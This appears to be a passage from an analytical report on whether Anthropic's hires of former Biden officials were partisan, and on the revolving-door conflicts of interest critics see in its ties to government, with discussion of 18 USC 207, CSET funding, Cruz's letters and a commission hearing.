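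Hiring Biden officials was also not enough to make a company an enemy of the administration. OpenAI had more of them, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, came up through Democratic campaigns. But *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had become the largest donor to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political fund. OpenAI had also supported the moratorium. The comparison is rough, because the Revolving Door Project made its count more than a year after the first complaints and did not adjust for company size. It still suggests that officials minded the hires mainly because Anthropic opposed them on other issues.

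That opposition was real, but it did not follow party lines very closely. By the time of the Senate vote, opposing the moratorium hardly identified someone as a Democrat. On chip sales to China, Amodei could cite two Republican senators who shared his view, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. He had also argued for chip controls before Chhabra arrived.

A search for people with recent experience of chip controls or model testing would have led Anthropic to much the same three hires in early 2025 without any partisan aim. Many such people were leaving the Biden administration, which had written the chip controls and set up the AI Safety Institute. This explanation does not account for every choice, since Republicans from Trump's first term were also available.

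Amodei's reply is harder to assess because it describes how the company chooses people, and outsiders can check only whom it chose. That record is mixed. Anthropic already employed Mary Croghan, a Republican, as a lobbyist when the first complaints appeared, and its lobbyists have since been about evenly divided between the parties. The senior Trump officials whom Amodei mentioned sat on the advisory council, which Anthropic had announced less than two months before he wrote. Chris Liddell joined the board in February 2026, and the company hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with Republican ties, only after the contract fight. Most of the prominent Republicans therefore arrived after officials had complained. Their arrival shows that Anthropic was willing to work with Trump's people, but it is weaker evidence of what the company intended when it hired Kelly and Chhabra.

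Better evidence of Anthropic's intentions is that it nearly hired a Republican in June 2025 for the job that went to Heck. According to The Information, the company called off the hire after further internal discussion. A company that excluded Republicans would not have come that close to hiring one. The reversal would support the partisan reading only if the candidate's party was the reason for it, and the promotion of an existing employee does not show that.

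Harrison Fields, the former Trump insider who was advising Anthropic, had been deputy White House press secretary from January to August 2025. In The Daily Beast's *Trump’s MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*, Fields said that he was not on the company's staff and did not lobby for it. The newsletter that broke the story said he had been a consultant since 2025, while Anthropic confirmed the relationship but said it dated from 2024. A continuous arrangement from 2024 would have overlapped with his White House job, so the company may have meant a looser arrangement or made a mistake. On either date, he is a counterexample to the idea that Anthropic avoided Trump's people. But while few people knew about his role, he could do little publicly to change officials' minds about the company.

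The best evidence of partisan feeling at Anthropic concerns people other than the Biden recruits. Amodei supported Harris and has given to Democrats. Heck's promotion in March 2026 drew protests from conservatives, including Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's adviser Stephen Miller. Fox News then reported that Heck had shared an article with the hashtag "#DumpTrump" in 2020. As head of public policy, however, she publicly backed a White House pledge to protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. A person's career is weaker evidence of partisanship than a post like Heck's. Michael had worked at the Pentagon under Obama, according to The Decoder, and nobody took that to mean he was working against Trump.

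### Biden's party or Biden's policies?

Sacks accused Anthropic of political hostility when he called it a "foe of the Trump administration". His charge that its staff lobby for "the old Biden AI agenda" is about policy and is easier to support. Chhabra and Buchanan helped design the chip controls, and both kept defending that approach after leaving government. Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep the AI diffusion rule, with changes.

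Officials who spend years on a policy usually believe in it, and may keep arguing for it whoever is president, without being loyal to Democrats. Chhabra's Senate testimony fits this explanation well. He criticised the Biden administration for moving too slowly on controls and praised Trump's for refusing to sell China the newest Nvidia chips. He was judging both by how strictly they applied a policy he had worked on. The Trump administration wants to sell more chips abroad, so its officials had good reason to expect him to disagree with them.

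By March 2026 Sacks himself was calling his disagreement with Anthropic philosophical. On the All-In podcast he said that the company wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). He allowed that Anthropic might believe in such rules rather than merely want to keep out competitors, but thought they would protect large companies either way. His claim was well supported for chips, since the diffusion rule made many foreign sales depend on a government licence. It was weaker for models, because SB 53, the Californian law that Anthropic backed, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols but not to ask permission to release a model.

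Other officials continued to treat the two questions as one. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, argued in October 2025 that the AI safety lobby was a traditional ally of the left and was angry about losing influence (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025). In June 2026, when Anthropic brought in the cybersecurity expert Katie Moussouris to assess the problem behind the export directive, the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A former White House deputy chief of staff pointed to the pronouns on her social media profile and a hat supporting Democrats in her photograph. Her politics could not settle the technical question she was assessing.

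### Other explanations

Albergotti suggested in May 2025 that Anthropic's stance might help it attract researchers who saw it as more principled, and might leave it better placed under the next president. He did not report that anyone at Anthropic had planned this. After the October quarrel, he rejected the idea that the company's safety warnings were a commercial tactic. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), he judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely disagreed with Sacks about what the technology would become. His two explanations are compatible, because a sincere position can also help with recruiting.

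Josh Hodges, one of the Republicans on Anthropic's advisory council, defended the company more directly. He told Fox News that Anthropic was "putting America first", because the armed forces had used its tools in major operations and it had given up hundreds of millions of dollars by cutting off Chinese-linked customers. He thought it reasonable to criticise companies for bias, but not to exclude a leading American developer "over vibes". Hodges is not a neutral judge, given his seat on the council, but his point about the Chinese customers is a good one, because a company that cared only about opposing Trump would have had little reason to give up that revenue.

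Kahn put more of the blame on Anthropic in Fortune in June 2026. He argued that the company had failed to adapt to an administration that valued loyalty, and counted the Biden hires among several moves that antagonised it. Meta had recruited Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term with close ties to his family, and Anthropic had made no comparable appointment. Anthropic had also taken its legal work away from two law firms that settled with Trump. That decision had nothing to do with AI policy, so it is better evidence of hostility to the president than hiring a chip control expert.

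Amodei gave a similar account of the quarrel in a message to staff that leaked in March 2026, though he blamed the administration. He wrote that it disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or praised him, had supported regulation, and had kept to its limits on military use. He did not mention the hires, and later apologised for the message's tone. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a right-leaning group that supports AI regulation, told Kahn that Anthropic could have lost the employees and customers who admired its stance if it had changed course.

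Kahn's criticism is persuasive about the effect of the hires, which were easy to attack in Washington, where officials read appointments as signals. It is less persuasive about what would have prevented the conflict, because a Trump ally in Chhabra's job would still have worked for a company that opposed the moratorium and refused the Pentagon's terms. Relations also improved while Chhabra and Kelly still worked at Anthropic and Heck was one of the two executives leading its negotiations with the White House. In June 2026, Trump said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*).

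## What conflicts of interest do critics see in moves between government and Anthropic?

The Trump officials objected to the recruits mainly because they were Democrats. Other critics, on the left and the right, object to the revolving door whichever party the officials served. They worry that officials who hope for a job with a company will favour it while still in office, and that former officials will sell an employer access to old colleagues or inside knowledge of how decisions are made. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, a chapter on government ethics, describes the pull of private employment as something federal law tries to regulate because it "cannot prohibit" it. One rule requires officials to step aside from certain matters while they negotiate for a job.

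The concern about officials doing favours for Anthropic while in office cannot apply to all of its recruits. Sellitto left the NSC in 2018, three years before the company existed, and Heck served under Obama. The concern applies most to Elizabeth Kelly. The institute she directed signed a testing agreement with Anthropic, and she joined the company about a month after leaving. OpenAI had a testing agreement too, so the agreement alone is not a sign of favouritism. When her job talks began, and whether she was still dealing with Anthropic then, would matter more.

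### What former officials may do

The main federal law on what people may do after leaving government is section 207 of the criminal code. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) describes four limits on people who leave the executive branch.

| Limit | Length | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Matters the official worked on | Life | Representing a private party on the same specific matter, if the official took a personal and substantial part in it |
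| Matters under the official's responsibility | Two years | The same, for a somewhat broader range of matters |
| Trade and treaty talks | One year | Assisting others on certain negotiations |
| Cooling-off period for senior officials | One year | Contacting the official's former department or agency to influence it |

The first two limits cover only matters that involve named parties, such as a contract or a licence application. The chip controls that Chhabra helped design are a general rule, so he may argue for tighter controls on Anthropic's behalf. A testing agreement does have named parties, so if Kelly took a substantial part in one, she is permanently barred from representing Anthropic to the government on it.

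The cooling-off period probably applied to Chhabra, who was a deputy assistant to the president. According to ethics guidance from NIH, the government's medical research agency, the period covers officials above a certain pay level and some presidential appointees. If Chhabra left with Biden in January 2025, he could not lobby his former White House colleagues until January 2026. But he could approach the Pentagon or the Commerce Department, which issues the chip rules. He could also testify to the Senate in December 2025, because the limit applies to contact with the executive branch.

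Advice behind the scenes is mostly legal. The cooling-off rule, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 207*, forbids "any communication to or appearance before" officials with intent to influence them. It doesn't forbid telling a colleague at Anthropic whom to call and what to say. The limit on trade and treaty talks is stricter because it also forbids assistance, but it defines a treaty as an agreement that needs the Senate's consent, so it probably doesn't cover Chhabra's talks with allies about chip equipment. From the first day, a company can therefore use most of what a former official knows, as long as someone else contacts the government.

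No critic seems to have publicly accused any of Anthropic's recruits of breaking these rules. That is only weak evidence that they all complied, because advice given inside a company rarely becomes public. Most of the criticism is about conduct the law permits.

### The money behind CSET

The most detailed accusation of a conflict concerns Ben Buchanan and starts before he had any known tie to Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records released under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Jason Matheny, who had founded CSET and then joined the White House, brought Buchanan in from CSET to help write AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and other outside bodies. Buchanan stayed on Georgetown's payroll, and the government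 reimbursed the university each month.

The Examiner then traces the funding behind CSET and Anthropic. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Buchanan then helped restrict chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such restrictions.

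These facts may all be right without showing that Moskovitz's investment influenced the policy. The reimbursements suggest that taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for Buchanan's White House work. Buchanan and his CSET colleagues had also argued for tighter chip controls before they joined the administration, when Anthropic was at most a few months old. A donor could have helped make those views prominent, but is unlikely to have done so to benefit a company that did not yet exist.

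The article also says that Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", but he rescinded the AI diffusion rule and left other controls on China in place. It leaves out the more direct connection, Buchanan's work as an outside adviser to Anthropic after he left government, which Albergotti had reported almost a year earlier. That work came too late to explain his appointment in 2021, but it is closer to what people usually mean by the revolving door.

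Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner cautions that ties to CSET do not mean that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often back people who already agree with them. It adds that some critics think this still gives the preferences of the wealthy too much weight in policy debates. The critics' claim is narrower and easier to defend than the article's opening suggestion that the arrangement is a possible conflict of interest.

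In 2025, after Buchanan had left the White House, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The stake was by then reportedly worth about $500 million.

### Senator Cruz's letters

The Examiner also cites Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, who raised the matter in July 2024. He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the departments of Commerce and Transportation, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks. The White House said agencies had met the early deadlines, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done the rest of the work, and asked for their names, duties and agreements. His request for a list was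 reasonable because agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the government's personnel office.

He went further in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Citing the New York Post, he wrote that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of AI fellows at the NSC, the Pentagon and Commerce, and concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. He did not give enough evidence to link a philanthropist's funding to large companies. Companies cannot lend staff under the IPA because the programme excludes for-profit organisations, as COSSA's *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows* explains. Their money would have to pass through a university or a charity.

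Cruz's letter to Raimondo is about Biden's executive order, which he thought would protect established companies by burdening new ones. Sacks later made a similar argument about Anthropic. The letter does not discuss the chip controls or mention Anthropic, Buchanan or Chhabra. The two officials it names for their ties to AI companies had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cruz also sent no letter to the NSC, where the chip controls were developed. The Examiner therefore uses a complaint about the executive order to support a story about the chip controls.

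Neither the Examiner's article nor Cruz's letter mentions Chhabra, though he had also been at CSET and would fit the Examiner's story about as well as Buchanan does. The Wire China mentioned his CSET link as history, not as an accusation.

The Washington Examiner has also criticised the Horizon Institute, a charity that places fellows in Congress and federal agencies. In its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a critic called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it does not pursue particular policies or screen fellows for their views.

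### Criticism of the security ties

The Revolving Door Project, which criticises such hires from the left, thinks AI companies hire former officials to get "lax regulations" and "lucrative contracts". Cruz, by contrast, thought the companies were using their people in government to obtain heavy regulation. The Project's claim about lax regulation does not fit Anthropic's public positions well, since the company backed California's AI safety law and opposed the moratorium. The claim about contracts is more plausible, because Anthropic sells to the Pentagon and has hired people who know how it works.

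Jacobin, a socialist magazine, focuses more on who oversees the company. Its article of 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, is about Richard Fontaine's seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fontaine runs CNAS and is also North American executive director of the Trilateral Commission, a private forum for officials, executives and academics. According to Anthropic's share prospectus, the trustees are meant to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Jacobin argues that if the trustees are there to protect humanity's long-term interests, the choice of trustees shows whose idea of those interests the company accepts. It sees growing ties between Anthropic, the national security establishment and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good.

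Jacobin's argument is more about Fontaine's outlook than corruption. It only requires that a person with his career will tend to see American power as good for humanity, not that he does favours for anyone. That is a fair point about a trust that claims to act for everyone. But he is one of four trustees on a trust with five seats, so his vote alone cannot decide who joins the board. The article's section on the Trilateral Commission adds little, since it relies heavily on the body's reputation and a 1975 report.

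A more ordinary conflict could arise at CNAS, which publishes research on AI policy while Fontaine, its chief executive, helps choose Anthropic's directors. Sellitto is also a fellow there. CNAS lists his articles on AI, including "Pacing AI without Washington", and his page gives his Anthropic job, so readers can take it into account. Fontaine owns no Anthropic shares as a trustee, which limits what he could gain from favourable research. But neither the disclosure nor the lack of shares settles whether CNAS would publish something damaging to Anthropic as readily as it would about a competitor.

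Criticism of Anthropic's security ties also comes from the right. The American Conservative reports that, according to a leaked booklet, Anthropic representatives attended a closed workshop with senior CIA and Australian officials on how Western security agencies might use large language models. The magazine says the researcher Jack Poulson uncovered the booklet in 2023, two years before Chhabra's arrival, so the company could meet intelligence officials even without its 2025 hires.

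### The commission hearing

Mike Kuiken and Josh Hodges, two members of Anthropic's advisory council, also sit on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, according to Intelligence Community News. Kuiken is its vice chair. The commission investigates economic ties with China and recommends laws to Congress, but it cannot make rules. On 17 February 2026, Chhabra testified before the commission on technology and relations between India and China.

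Hodges and Kuiken both questioned Chhabra at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on India, China, and the Balance of Power in the Indo-Pacific* (2026). Hodges asked how the United States could build a trusted technology market with India without giving Beijing a way in. Kuiken asked the whole panel about emerging technologies, India's space industry and open-source AI. He also recalled something Chhabra had told him about India while still in government.

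Nobody mentioned Anthropic during Chhabra's panel. The co-chair introduced him as a Hoover fellow and former NSC official, and *Testimony of Tarun Chhabra* (Chhabra, 2026) lists only his Hoover title at the top. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission did disclose his Anthropic job in the biography it posted, *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution*.

Most of the testimony covered subjects that had little to do with Anthropic's business, such as nuclear power, jet engines and medicines. The exchange on open-source AI was more closely related. Kuiken said that 17 of the 20 leading open models on one popular site were Chinese. Chhabra warned about the risks of Chinese models and compared distillation to "industrial espionage". Anthropic competes with those models and had cited distillation when it cut off Chinese-owned customers, so his employer had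 an interest in the answer. It would have been better to state that interest aloud. The transcript does not show who invited him and contains no sign that the council was involved.

### Influence or shared views?

Careers would overlap if Anthropic were buying influence, but also if a small group of specialists agreed with each other and kept meeting. Evidence that an official changed position after the company approached them, or gave Anthropic something its competitors did not get, would distinguish between these explanations. Messages between officials and the company about a pending decision would be even better evidence.

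Little evidence of this has surfaced. Chhabra and Buchanan held their views on chips before they took office, and the chip controls applied to the whole industry. The Examiner's documents concern how Buchanan was hired, not what anyone asked him to do. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the NSC had informal channels to unnamed AI companies, which is the most promising lead, but asking industry for facts is a normal part of making policy.

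Other companies also hire from government, OpenAI even more than Anthropic. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), the Revolving Door Project's running list, covers the whole industry and was last updated in September. Earlier complaints about the IPA centred on Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to ten agencies after Politico reported that Schmidt's money was helping to pay for fellows in the Biden administration.

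Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described Anthropic's advisory council as a way to lock in government business and secure "policy headroom", and found nothing like it at competing AI companies. Yet Google, OpenAI and xAI had won the same $200 million Pentagon agreement as Anthropic without such a council. The council's members also could not prevent the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply chain risk six months after the council was announced, though they may have helped in ways that outsiders cannot see.

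By October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting former Trump officials for senior posts, according to 财联社's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The worry that officials might do favours for a future employer applies more strongly to those serving now than to Biden's officials. When Buchanan and Chhabra worked on the first chip controls in 2022, Anthropic was small and had not yet released a product. An official who decides on AI contracts or export orders today can see it as a likely and well-paying employer.
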